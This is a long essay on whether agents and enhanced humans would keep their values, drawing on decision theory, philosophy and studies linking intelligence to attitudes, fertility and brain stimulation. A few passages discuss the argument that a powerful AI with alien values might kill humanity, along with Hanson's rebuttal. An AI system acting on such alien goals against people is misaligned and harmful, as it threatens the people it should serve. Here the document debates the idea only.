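Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She does not press it, so she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and does not paint on the second, when she no longer has it. An online critic replied that Marian is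 irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is choosing not to get one. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires and also finds that rationality favours choices that preserve those desires.

Another participant in the debate distinguished two ways of judging the future. If *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, an agent can try to maximise either of these:

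- Σ V₀(*s*ₜ), which scores every future moment by the values the agent has now
- Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ), which scores each moment by the values the agent will have then

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He expects to save 50 lives if he refuses it and to take 10 if he swallows it, so by his present values refusing scores 50 and accepting scores −10. Now suppose someone offers him a different pill, which would make him value each breath as much as he now values saving a life. By his present values, this pill is worthless. But if he scored each moment by the values he would have then, thirty years of breathing would score more than 200 million, and he ought to take the pill. An agent that scored its options this way would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

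People seem to use both methods, depending on what they care about. A chess enthusiast may not mind preferring bridge in ten years' time, as long as they enjoy themselves, but would probably be horrified at the thought of no longer caring about their daughter. Katja Grace gives a similar example in a conversation that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She enjoys broccoli and would be happy to enjoy some other food instead, but she would not want to stop enjoying food altogether. The argument from Gandhi's pill therefore applies more strongly to concern for other people than to tastes and hobbies.

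Omohundro allowed three exceptions, two of which he thought unlikely to matter. An agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own goals, or might delete part of a very long list of values to save storage. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence, and it is the most relevant to people. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by attacking you. If you retaliated, the rival would lose 20 but you would lose 5, so the rival attacks, expecting you not to retaliate. If you could make yourself want revenge for its own sake, and prove that you had done so, the rival would not attack. A peaceful person might therefore choose to become vengeful to keep the peace, and enhanced people who could inspect each other's minds could prove such a change much more easily.

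### How people's values change anyway

Gandhi can refuse the pill because someone offers it to him and tells him what it does, but most changes in human values happen without such an offer. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who drives to a shop only to buy groceries. After a hundred trips, the driver has grown fond of the route and misses it after moving to another city, so what began as a means has become an end. They suggest that the human brain tends to merge different kinds of value into a single sense that something is valuable.

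An enhanced human could change in the same way. Someone might take up biology to cure a sick child and gradually come to love biology more than anything else, without ever deciding to care less about the child.

It is also hard to protect a value without knowing what it is. In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the economist Robin Hanson says people don't know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Grace agrees that people often can't tell. An enhanced human might understand their own motives much better, but might also find that the question never had a definite answer.

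Reflection can correct some of these changes, but its results may depend on the order of a person's experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day when they were about five to seven years old. These people doubt that they would have had the same thought later, or that it would have affected them as much. If they are right, two enhanced copies of the same child might both reflect carefully and still grow up to want different things. But people are poor judges of what caused their own development, and a child inclined to think such thoughts may well have had a similar one soon afterwards.

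Small changes can also add up. Suppose a person's values are like a compass direction, and the person approves of any change of up to 5 degrees. If every change is 5 degrees clockwise, their values will be at right angles to the original ones after 18 changes and opposite to them after 36. If each 5-degree change is equally likely to be to the left or the right, their values will typically be about 50 degrees from the original ones after 100 changes. A person who saw only the next step would approve of each change, but one who foresaw all 36 steps towards opposite values would have reason to refuse the first, as Gandhi refuses the pill.

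People sometimes choose to change without knowing what they will want afterwards. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Vampires report that their lives are wonderful, but a human cannot know what it is like to be one, and the change would also alter what the person wants. Paul thinks becoming a parent is similar. People travel, study and start families knowing that these things may change their values, and most do not avoid them for that reason.

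Paul's argument weakens the comparison between enhancement and Gandhi's pill. Gandhi knows that the pill would make him a murderer, which is reason enough to refuse it. Someone considering a large increase in intelligence would not know what they would come to care about, so they might not be able to decide clearly using their present values.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes an answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Roughly, a person should take a weighted average of how well each option does by the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose a woman who cares most about her family could have an enhancement that would make her care most about mathematics. By her present values, staying as she is scores 10 and the enhancement scores 4. By the values she would have afterwards, the enhanced life scores 12. If *w* is the weight she gives to her future self, and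 past selves are left out for simplicity, the enhancement scores

4 × (1 − *w*) + 12 × *w* = 4 + 8*w*

If she stays as she is, her future self will share her present values, so that option scores 10 whatever weight *w* she gives her future self's values. She should accept the enhancement only if *w* is above 0.75. But if the enhancement also made her so easily pleased that she would score her new life at 100, any weight above about 0.06 would be enough. Giving weight to future selves' values is fair when a person matures, but it also favours any change that makes the person delighted with whatever results.

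### Editing one's own desires

Until recently, people had few ways to change their basic desires on purpose. Willpower works poorly against hunger, but semaglutide and similar drugs have made hunger much easier to reduce, and many people pay for them for that reason. Advances in biology may eventually give people similar control over other desires through drugs, brain implants or changes to genes. AI systems could also change people's desires by producing advice and entertainment tailored to persuade each person.

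Genetic changes may matter most because children inherit them. Culture already changes people's values a great deal, but a shared human biology limits how far it can go and how long a fashion lasts. If a craze for blue cheese swept the world today, it would fade, partly because many people can't stand the smell. If parents could give their children an inborn love of blue cheese, the craze might last until some later generation edited the trait out. People could edit jealousy, loyalty or concern for strangers in the same way.

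One objection is that taking semaglutide doesn't change what anyone ultimately wants. Patients give up some pleasure in eating to become healthier or more attractive, which they wanted all along. On this view, rational people would never edit a terminal value, and anyone who seems to do so has only found a better means to an end. This explains semaglutide well, but it works less well for a Christian who wants to become a better Christian, which involves coming to love God and other people for their own sake. That is a desire to have different terminal values, and versions of it are common in many religions.

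The same techniques could also prevent values from changing. Parents have always had limited power over what their children come to value, because children grow up and meet other people. Parents who could edit genes might make their descendants permanently share their attachments, including some the descendants would be better off without. Whether editing makes values drift or keeps them fixed depends on who controls it and what they want.

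A powerful AI that tried to give people whatever they wanted would not solve this problem, because it would influence what they wanted. It would also be hard to make the AI serve the desires people would have had without its influence, because once AI affected education, work and entertainment, nobody could say with much confidence what those desires would have been.

### Drives, priorities and endorsement

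Whether a person has kept their values can mean at least three things. They may still have the same drives, such as hunger, lust and love of their children. They may have the same priorities, so that they would make the same choice when two of these conflict. Or they may have only changed in ways that they would have endorsed beforehand, had they understood what was going to happen. The answers can differ:

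| Case | Same drives? | Same priorities? | Would the person have endorsed the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents accept healthier children without their DNA | Yes | Yes | No change to endorse |
| A patient takes a drug to reduce hunger | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| A young man becomes a monk and gives up sex | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A scientist's love of research gradually crowds out family | Yes | No | Probably not |
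| Gandhi unknowingly swallows the murder pill | No | No | No |

Evidence that drives persist is therefore weak evidence that their relative strength would stay the same. A scientist who neglects their family may love them as much as ever but love research more. Enhancement could easily have this effect, since a person who became brilliant at mathematics might enjoy it much more while enjoying other things as much as before.

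It is hard to establish whether a person endorses a change to themselves. They may at first be disgusted by a description of their future self, and that disgust might fade once they understood the reasons for the change, or only once they had changed. It also matters which version of the person endorses the change. In the compass example, the person at each step approves of the next step, but the person at the start would not approve of the last.

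### Whether the argument against AI applies to all descendants

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "seem[s] to prove too much". He takes them to argue that training a mind tells us little about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that a powerful mind with other aims will kill us. He replies that selection and culture will change our human descendants too. We could divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them" in any way we like. If nobody can predict what the larger group will want, the same argument implies that it will kill the smaller one, and that we should prevent the larger group from ever existing.

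Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it will change faster. He replied that cultural change is also fast, and that the number of events creatures live through matters more than the number of calendar years. He also thinks that past training probably tells us something about what a mind will later want, and that it is probably possible to influence a mind after its early stages.

A reader answered him in the comments on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that a competent engineer can improve an engine's design, even though random changes to the blueprint will ruin it and most ways of banging pieces of iron together do not produce a working engine. In the same way, the reader argued, creatures who value fun can deliberately create others who value it. *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI* similarly defends parents who would choose genes compatible with a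 child valuing friendship rather than genes for a child who only wanted to build large stacks of rocks.

The reply is right that deliberate changes are safer than random ones, but it does not explain why human values have lasted as well as they have. Hardly anyone designed the cultural changes of the last few thousand years. A better explanation is that each generation inherited almost the same brain, even as culture and circumstances changed. If so, ordinary descendants are a poor comparison for AI, and Hanson's objection is much weaker when applied to them. It is less weakened for enhanced humans, because enhancement would alter the brain itself. Deliberate design also counts partly in favour of AI, whose developers choose the training data. One participant in a discussion of Hanson's essay quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs that people have bred to be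 friendly.

Hanson thinks values have already changed enormously. In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, he says that people of the distant past would object that we neglect their gods, disrespect our elders, are promiscuous and put romance before duty to family. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that most of them, once they got over the shock, would see much good in our world and come to accept most of our values. For example, someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons might stop after learning that worship had no practical benefit. Hanson answers that people did not hold most of their attitudes to marriage, war or death for practical reasons.

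Hanson and Mowshowitz are partly talking about different things, because Hanson mostly lists changed priorities, while Mowshowitz asks what people would endorse on reflection. Grace suspects that core values have changed little and gives the experience of happiness as an example. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, but that would also be a change of priority, since they presumably enjoyed being happy.

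Hanson also asks how broadly to describe a value. A music lover might accept the loss of a favourite song as long as people still like hip hop, or the loss of hip hop as long as they like music, or even the loss of music as long as they enjoy something equally complex and skilful. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. That seems correct, but it leaves open how much of the present an enhanced human would have to keep. Hanson would accept descendants with very strange values if the alternative was a civilisation that never left the solar system.

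### Whether greater intelligence would bring better ethics

Changed values might also be better. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligent machine might become ethical by trying to work out its own goals. Even the goal "make paperclips" leaves open whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper, or if nobody is left to use it. A programmer cannot settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. But an ultimate goal seems impossible to learn, because any standard for correcting it would itself be the real goal.

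Petersen answers that an agent can correct its goals by making them fit with each other and with its beliefs, as people appear to do. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we say his values have improved, and it doesn't help much to insist that he was pursuing happiness all along.

The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who does not care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. To save money, she books an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday. But when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks that Hortense is more like two people at war than one person with a consistent plan. He concludes that a coherent agent has to take its future selves' goals into account.

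For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between its past self and its designers, so the software would treat its designers' goals as relevant to its own, and then the goals of everyone connected with the designers. He thinks ethical reasoning is more or less the process of making all these goals fit together.

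He puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument needs many claims to be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would give about the same figure. He also grants that a machine with a simple goal, such as one its makers specified precisely, might never need to reason in this way.

That exception would not apply to an enhanced human, whose goals would be at least as complicated as ours. But a person can notice that the boundary between themselves and others is blurred without caring about others equally. A parent who learned that a stranger's child was genetically almost identical to their own would still favour their own child. A person can also be consistent and cruel. Petersen acknowledges this, citing Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

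If Petersen is right, enhancement might weaken an ancestral value by improving a person's ethics. Someone who became fully impartial would no longer put their own children first. Many people, including many who admire impartiality in judges, would see this as a loss. They might accept a parent who cared more about strangers than parents do now, as long as that parent still cared most about their own child.

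Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* describes an older form of this disagreement. Followers of David Hume hold that learning more about the world helps people get what they want but should not change their basic desires, while followers of Immanuel Kant hold that some things are worth wanting and that rational beings will eventually agree on them. It also raises the possibility that rational beings might agree on a purpose to which humans are irrelevant. An enhanced human who discovered such a purpose would have to choose between it and their family.

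### Why Yudkowsky would rather enhance people

Yudkowsky told Patel that a saner world would stop AI development and work on making people smarter. He did not expect this to happen and called enhancement a desperate measure. His suggestions included drugs that make adults smarter, since there might be no time to raise a new generation, and brain scanners that help people notice when they are rationalising. He also mentioned scanning a brain, running it as a computer program and improving the program. He considered some of these methods dangerous, but much less deadly than AI.

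This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that people lose interest in genetic fitness as they get smarter, because he doesn't want them to care about it. He wants them to keep values such as kindness, which enhanced humans would start with. If human values drifted 40 degrees on the compass, they would still point in roughly the same direction, whereas he expects an AI's values to point somewhere else entirely from the start.

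Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of curiosity, which leads people to investigate things without first working out whether doing so is worthwhile. A mind that could work this out might discard curiosity as a crude substitute for the calculation. But people are fond of being curious, so an enhanced human who no longer needed curiosity would still have a reason to keep it. The same is probably true of kindness and love of family, though it may not be true of jealousy or the fear of public speaking, which many people would be glad to lose.

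This is a reasonable case for expecting better results from enhanced humans than from an AI with alien values. It depends on AI values being alien, which we can only establish with evidence about AI systems, and it is strongest for modest enhancement. Yudkowsky's own warning about people bred to be nicer than anyone has ever been applies equally to people who are smarter than anyone has ever been. A slightly smarter person would still be within the range where we know how human minds behave, but might not be smart enough for the work Yudkowsky has in mind.

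Enhanced humans who kept their ancestral values could also be dangerous, because those values include a desire for status and a readiness to favour one's own group. Most people can do little harm in pursuing these aims, since their rivals are about as clever as they are. A few enhanced people with ordinary ambitions could do more harm, because they would have no equally clever rivals.

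## Observed links between intelligence, brain changes and values

People already differ a good deal in intelligence, and drugs and surgery have changed many patients' brains. These cases give some idea of what enhancement might do to values, though neither kind is a close match. Most highly intelligent people have unaltered brains, and patients whose treatment changes their motives do not usually become more intelligent.

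### Test scores and social attitudes

In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale compared the intelligence test scores of 7,070 British people at age ten with their social attitudes at thirty. Those who had scored higher tended to be less racist, more socially liberal, more supportive of working women and more trusting of democratic politics. Educational qualifications explained part of the link, but the social class of people's jobs explained none of it.

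Calling these attitudes enlightened, as the title does, is a value judgement that a traditionalist would be unlikely to share, but the pattern is common. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 67 studies, 57 of which found that people with higher cognitive ability were less conservative on social and cultural questions. The average correlation between ability and right-wing attitudes was −0.20. It was stronger for authoritarianism (−0.30) and weaker for general conservatism (−0.13).

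A correlation of 0.20 is small. If we picked one person with an IQ of 115 and another with an IQ of 100, the first would have less right-wing attitudes than the second about 56% of the time.

The link between intelligence and values also depends on the topic. In two British groups of more than 7,100 people each, children with higher intelligence scores grew up to be more conservative about economics, with effects of 0.20 and 0.26 (*Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?*). In a sample of American families, people with higher scores were less conservative about economics. Intelligence evidently does not lead people to the same views on taxes and public spending everywhere.

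Studies of moral values disagree too. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a survey of more than 15,000 Australians. Those with higher intelligence scores cared more about independence, kindness and everyone's welfare, and less about security, tradition and conformity. But Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates tested 1,320 British adults and found that those with higher ability gave less weight to all six moral values on their questionnaire, including care for others (GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less about moral values*). The results may differ because surveys of personal values usually measure what people put first, while a moral questionnaire measures how strongly they agree with statements, and clever people may be warier of strong statements.

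*Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. The studies found no relation between intelligence and a preference for the choice with the best overall result, which gives little support to philosophers who hope that intelligence leads to impartial ethics.

### Comparisons within families

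Clever children tend to have educated parents, who may pass on liberal views directly. Comparing siblings controls for much of this influence, because they share parents and a home. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 300 American families, some with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics in their early thirties. Across the whole sample, 15 extra IQ points were associated with views 0.35 standard deviations further left. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

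Edwards and colleagues also used polygenic scores, which add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Each child inherits a random selection of the parents' variants, so once researchers control for the parents' scores, the remaining differences between children's scores are roughly random. This method gave an effect of 0.54. But the sample was so small that the test had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, and significant results from such weak tests tend to be exaggerated. The variants might also affect politics through personality rather than intelligence. When the researchers also controlled for education and income, they could no longer distinguish the genetic effect from zero.

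Ordinary surveys probably overstate many influences on politics. *Quantifying Bias from Measurable and Unmeasurable Confounders Across Three Domains* (Ahlskog and Oskarsson, 2022) compared identical twins in Sweden on 34 political questions and found substantial bias in most of the usual estimates. But according to Edwards and colleagues, the estimates for IQ hardly changed when the Swedish researchers compared people within families. Some of the link between intelligence and social attitudes therefore looks real.

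It is less clear that intelligence alone changes people's values. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which clever children became more progressive during their twenties, mainly if they went to college. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, which compares British siblings, also shows that graduates' attitudes changed between youth and adulthood, often more than non-graduates' did. A Swedish twin study, *It matters what and where we measure*, concludes that the effect of education probably depends on the time and place.

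Trust in other people follows a similar pattern. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that more intelligent people are more trusting on average, but that the link is much weaker in poorer countries and among people who had a hard childhood. It suggests that people in harsh surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is worthwhile. Intelligence may therefore partly help people to learn whatever their surroundings teach, which would explain why its effects on attitudes vary so much. If so, the values of enhanced humans would depend heavily on who taught them.

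### The priorities of exceptionally able people

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed very able American children since the 1970s. Its two earliest groups were 13-year-olds in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,650 of them about four decades later. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies, far more than one would expect in the general population.

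A later group more closely resembles enhanced humans. In the early 1980s the researchers identified 334 twelve-year-olds whose scores on a college entrance test put them in about the top one in 10,000. At around 50, most of those who responded were married and doing well, with median incomes of $170,000 for men and $101,000 for women. When the researchers asked what made life worth living, 68% of the men and 75% of the women mentioned family, while 18% of the men and 25% of the women mentioned work.

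People in the top 1% had mentioned family slightly less often (60% and 69%) and work less often (12% and 14%). These figures show no sign that attachment to family weakens between the top one in 100 and the top one in 10,000. The differences between men's and women's priorities were similar in both groups.

Great ability also did not produce an unlimited desire to achieve. About a quarter of the women in the most able group, and fewer than a tenth of the men, would not work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job. Others in the group would happily have worked 80.

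These results are self-reported, and only about 69% of the most able group responded. People can also say that family matters most and still spend most evenings at work. But if high intelligence tended to make people lose ordinary attachments, these results are one place we would expect to see it.

### Intelligence and having children

In *Intelligence and childlessness*, Kanazawa (2014) used data from a study of people born in Britain in one week of 1958, who took 11 ability tests between the ages of 7 and 16. Both men and women who wanted to remain childless when asked at 23 had scored higher on average than those who wanted children. By 47, childless women had an average childhood IQ of 105.3, compared with 101.7 for mothers. Childless men and fathers did not differ significantly.

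Kanazawa reports that 15 extra IQ points reduced a woman's odds of becoming a mother by 21 to 25%. The drop in probability is smaller. In his simplest model, about 85% of women with an IQ of 100 become mothers, compared with about 80% of women with an IQ of 115.

Swedish men show a different pattern. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) linked military conscripts' test scores to official records of their children. The data covered 779,146 men, including many whom a survey would miss. Men in the lowest of nine score groups had 1.41 children on average, while men in the groups above the median had 1.87 to 1.89. In comparisons between brothers, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than men with median scores, and men in the highest group had 0.09 more.

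Most of the difference is therefore among the men with the lowest scores, who were about twice as likely to be childless. Poor health and difficulty finding a partner may explain much of this. *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?* (2020), by the same researchers, found that marriage accounted for much of the link and income for only part of it. Because cleverer men started having children later, men with low scores had about twice as many children before 30 as those with the highest scores. A study that stopped at 30 would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion.

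Kolk and Barclay's review of earlier research shows how much the relationship varies:

| People studied | Link between intelligence and number of children |
|---|---|
| Americans born in the early twentieth century | None clear, perhaps positive during the baby boom |
| Americans born later | Slightly to moderately negative, especially for women |
| Scottish men and women | None overall |
| People in Taiwan and China | Negative |
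| Norwegian and Swedish men | Positive |

Money and opportunity could produce any of these patterns. If raising a child takes 3,000 hours from a parent's paid work, it costs £30,000 for someone who earns £10 an hour and £90,000 for someone who earns £30. The better-paid parent loses more pay but can also afford more, so they might have fewer children or more. If their partner does all the childcare, as has traditionally been the case for well-paid fathers, they lose no pay and still have the advantage of a higher income. If the state replaces 80% of lost pay, the costs fall to £6,000 and £18,000, and a good career becomes less of an obstacle for mothers. Kolk and Barclay had no test scores for women, but they note that Swedish women with more education no longer have fewer children than other women.

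Kanazawa prefers an evolutionary explanation, which he calls the Savanna-IQ Interaction Hypothesis. He thinks general intelligence evolved to deal with problems that were new to our ancestors, and that intelligent people are therefore more likely to adopt preferences that our ancestors did not have. In his view, these include voluntary childlessness, atheism, staying up late and concern for unrelated strangers.

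One reason to doubt this is that the hypothesis predicts that cleverer men will also remain childless more often, but they did not. It is also too easy to decide after seeing the results which preferences count as new. Childlessness by choice may be new, but so are fertility clinics, and a theorist could have used those to predict that clever people would have more children.

Kanazawa argues that careers cannot explain his result because it holds after he controls for education and earnings. But he measured earnings at 23, which in his data correlate at only about 0.05 with earnings at 33, so they are a poor guide to a woman's career. When he used average earnings over several decades instead, the effect of intelligence on motherhood was no longer significant. He replies that childless women earn more because they have more time for work, which is probably true of some of them. Still, women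 who earned more at 23 were less likely to have children, while men who earned more were more likely to. A conflict between careers and motherhood would explain this difference much better than a general taste for novelty.

None of these studies shows that intelligence changes how much people love the children they have.

### How values change during adulthood

Values can be stable in two ways. People may keep the same ranking relative to one another, or the average may stay the same. If everyone became equally more cautious with age, the most cautious people at 20 would still be the most cautious at 60, even though average caution had risen.

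The first kind of stability increases with age, at least for personality. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies of personality traits and estimated the correlation between people's scores about seven years apart. It was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.74 between 50 and 70. Political scientists' similar "impressionable years" theory holds that surroundings influence people's politics most in late adolescence and early adulthood (PsyPost's *How childhood class alters the genetic pathways of political ideology*).

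In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that many students from conservative families became more liberal at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. When researchers went back to the same women in 1984, most were still liberal. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) found similar stability in surveys that questioned the same Americans three times over four years. On most subjects, people's answers shifted temporarily and then returned to a settled position, though lasting change was more common among the young and on some public issues, such as gay rights.

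Becoming a parent can change priorities well after college. The researchers who followed the precocious children also surveyed top science graduate students at 25 and 35. Men's and women's priorities diverged over those ten years, more so among parents, apparently because the mothers' priorities changed. These women were no less intelligent than before, and it would be odd to say that they had failed to keep their values.

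People also seem to expect too little change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. At every age, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said they had changed over the previous ten. People may overestimate how much they have changed, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious when people feel sure, before an enhancement, that they will care about the same things afterwards.

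### Drugs and electrodes that change motives

The values of healthy adults change slowly, but a drug can alter a person's motives within months. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, and many take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. Some patients who had never had a gambling problem begin to gamble compulsively after starting these drugs.

The largest early study of this was DOMINION, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010). They assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and eating. At least one of these affected 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others.

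The study compared different patients at one time, so it cannot prove on its own that the drugs caused the compulsions. But there is a strong case that they did, because the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose, and people who take the same drugs for restless legs can develop them too.

A patient taking the drugs may know the odds on a slot machine as well as ever, still love the family whose savings are disappearing, and gamble anyway. This fits the distinction between wanting and liking. In most cases the motive was probably already there and became much stronger. Many patients are horrified by what they did once the urge has gone. But more than four fifths of those taking the drugs had none of the four disorders, so interfering with dopamine does not reliably overturn a person's priorities.

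Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a steady current, has produced some stranger cases. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe a Dutch man who had the operation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been a great music lover, but some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

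Another Dutch patient, whose case Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004, had brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. It let him move again but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it he was calm but bedridden. His doctors switched the stimulator off and, while his judgement was sound, asked him which life he preferred. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He thus endorsed the change beforehand, as the thought experiments about enhancement require, though he chose it to be able to move and accepted mania as a side effect.

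In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported that many of 29 Parkinson's patients felt unlike themselves after successful surgery for deep brain stimulation (DBS). Philosophers have since debated at length whether stimulation changes who a person is. *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, by Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, objects that this literature rests on very few first-hand studies and repeats the same cases. The literature probably does overstate how common such changes are. It is also hard to know how much of a change is due to the stimulation, because Parkinson's disease itself affects personality and doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, which can end a compulsion or leave someone apathetic.

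The case of a man who began to enjoy Johnny Cash's music during deep brain stimulation is better evidence that the stimulation itself can change what a person enjoys, because he liked the music only while the stimulator was on.

### Change from one generation to the next

Average intelligence test scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Schooling expanded and values changed over the same period, so the timing alone does not show that people became more liberal because they became cleverer.

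The rise in intelligence test scores is too small to explain the change in attitudes to interracial marriage. In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. Test scores would have risen by about 19 points in that time. The meta-analysis of 67 studies found a correlation of −0.28 between intelligence and ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own ethnic group. If this link were the whole explanation, a 19-point rise would have increased approval from 4% to only about 8%.

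This is only a rough calculation. Clever people may have changed their minds early and then persuaded everyone else, so intelligence may have affected society more than it affected any one person. Kolk and Barclay similarly suggest that high-status groups adopted small families first, and that the preference then spread until it had little to do with intelligence or income. But laws, political movements and everyday contact between people surely caused much of the change too.

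Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that intelligence test scores among Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and declined for those born later. Both trends appeared when brothers were compared, so the causes must lie largely in the environment. Norwegians' social attitudes did not return to those of the 1950s as scores fell.

Some values have changed much less. In nearly every country the World Values Survey covers, a large majority of people say family is very important to them, even where most now have small families. However, the way people rank family against work and religion has shifted.

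### Cognitive enhancement today

Current methods of enhancing intelligence are weak. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved healthy adults' performance on mental tests by about 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21. On an IQ scale, these would be gains of two or three points while the drug is active. The drugs may not help at all with harder problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people such drugs before asking them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. The participants tried harder and took longer, but the quality of their effort fell.

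These drugs may also affect motivation more than ability. Andrew Westbrook and colleagues (2020) found that methylphenidate made some people more willing to do demanding mental work for money, apparently by making them attend more to the benefits than to the effort involved. For example, a student who takes it may be more willing to study but no better at it.

School is probably the best-established way to raise intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. But schools also teach values, so studying the effects of schooling is a poor way to find out how intelligence alone affects values. Brain implants now let some paralysed people control computers, but no trial has shown that they make anyone more intelligent.

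Embryo selection could have permanent effects. Parents who use IVF often have several embryos, and in 2025 at least two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, offered to rank them by predicted intelligence. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) found that polygenic scores, which are calculated from DNA, accounted for 12% of the differences in cognitive ability between people in early adulthood. Part of these scores' accuracy among unrelated people comes from differences between families (*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*), which do not help parents choose among their own embryos.

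A newer score looks stronger even within families. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* gives an association of 0.448 with ability, after correcting for errors in the tests. If this means that one standard deviation of the score adds 0.448 standard deviations of ability, the expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is roughly

15 × 0.448 × 0.71 × *e*(*n*)

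The factor 0.71 accounts for siblings differing less than strangers, and *e*(*n*) is how far the highest of *n* random draws tends to be above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, so the gains are about 5.5 and 7.3 IQ points over a randomly chosen embryo. Real gains would often be smaller, since many couples have fewer embryos and not every embryo leads to a birth. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering this kind of selection as a clinical service.

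A gain of 7 points would leave a child well within the normal range. Judging by the sibling comparison in Edwards and colleagues' study, it might move the child's adult politics about an eighth of a standard deviation to the left, a shift too small for a parent to notice. Children whose parents chose them this way are still very young, so nobody will know much about their adult values before the 2040s.

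### How far the data can be stretched

An IQ of about 156 puts someone in the top one in 10,000. An enhanced human might be far beyond that, but it is unclear what an IQ of, say, 250 would mean. IQ scores rank people against each other, and on the usual scale fewer than one person in 10²³ would score that high.

Extending these trends to an IQ of 250 gives opposite predictions for women and men, and there is little reason to believe either. Kanazawa's simplest model implies that about 22% of women with that IQ would become mothers. Kolk and Barclay's comparison of Swedish brothers gives an average increase of 0.074 children for every 7.5 IQ points, so men with an IQ of 250 would have about 1.5 more children than men with an IQ of 100. But even the highest-scoring men in the Swedish data had only 0.09 more children than their average-scoring brothers, when the trend predicts 0.30 more.

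Shared culture is another limit of this evidence. The most able children in the American study grew up with ordinary classmates, watched the same television as them and mostly married people less unusual than themselves. This may be a large part of why their priorities were ordinary. A single enhanced person would be in a similar position, but a large community of enhanced people could develop its own culture and raise its children in it.

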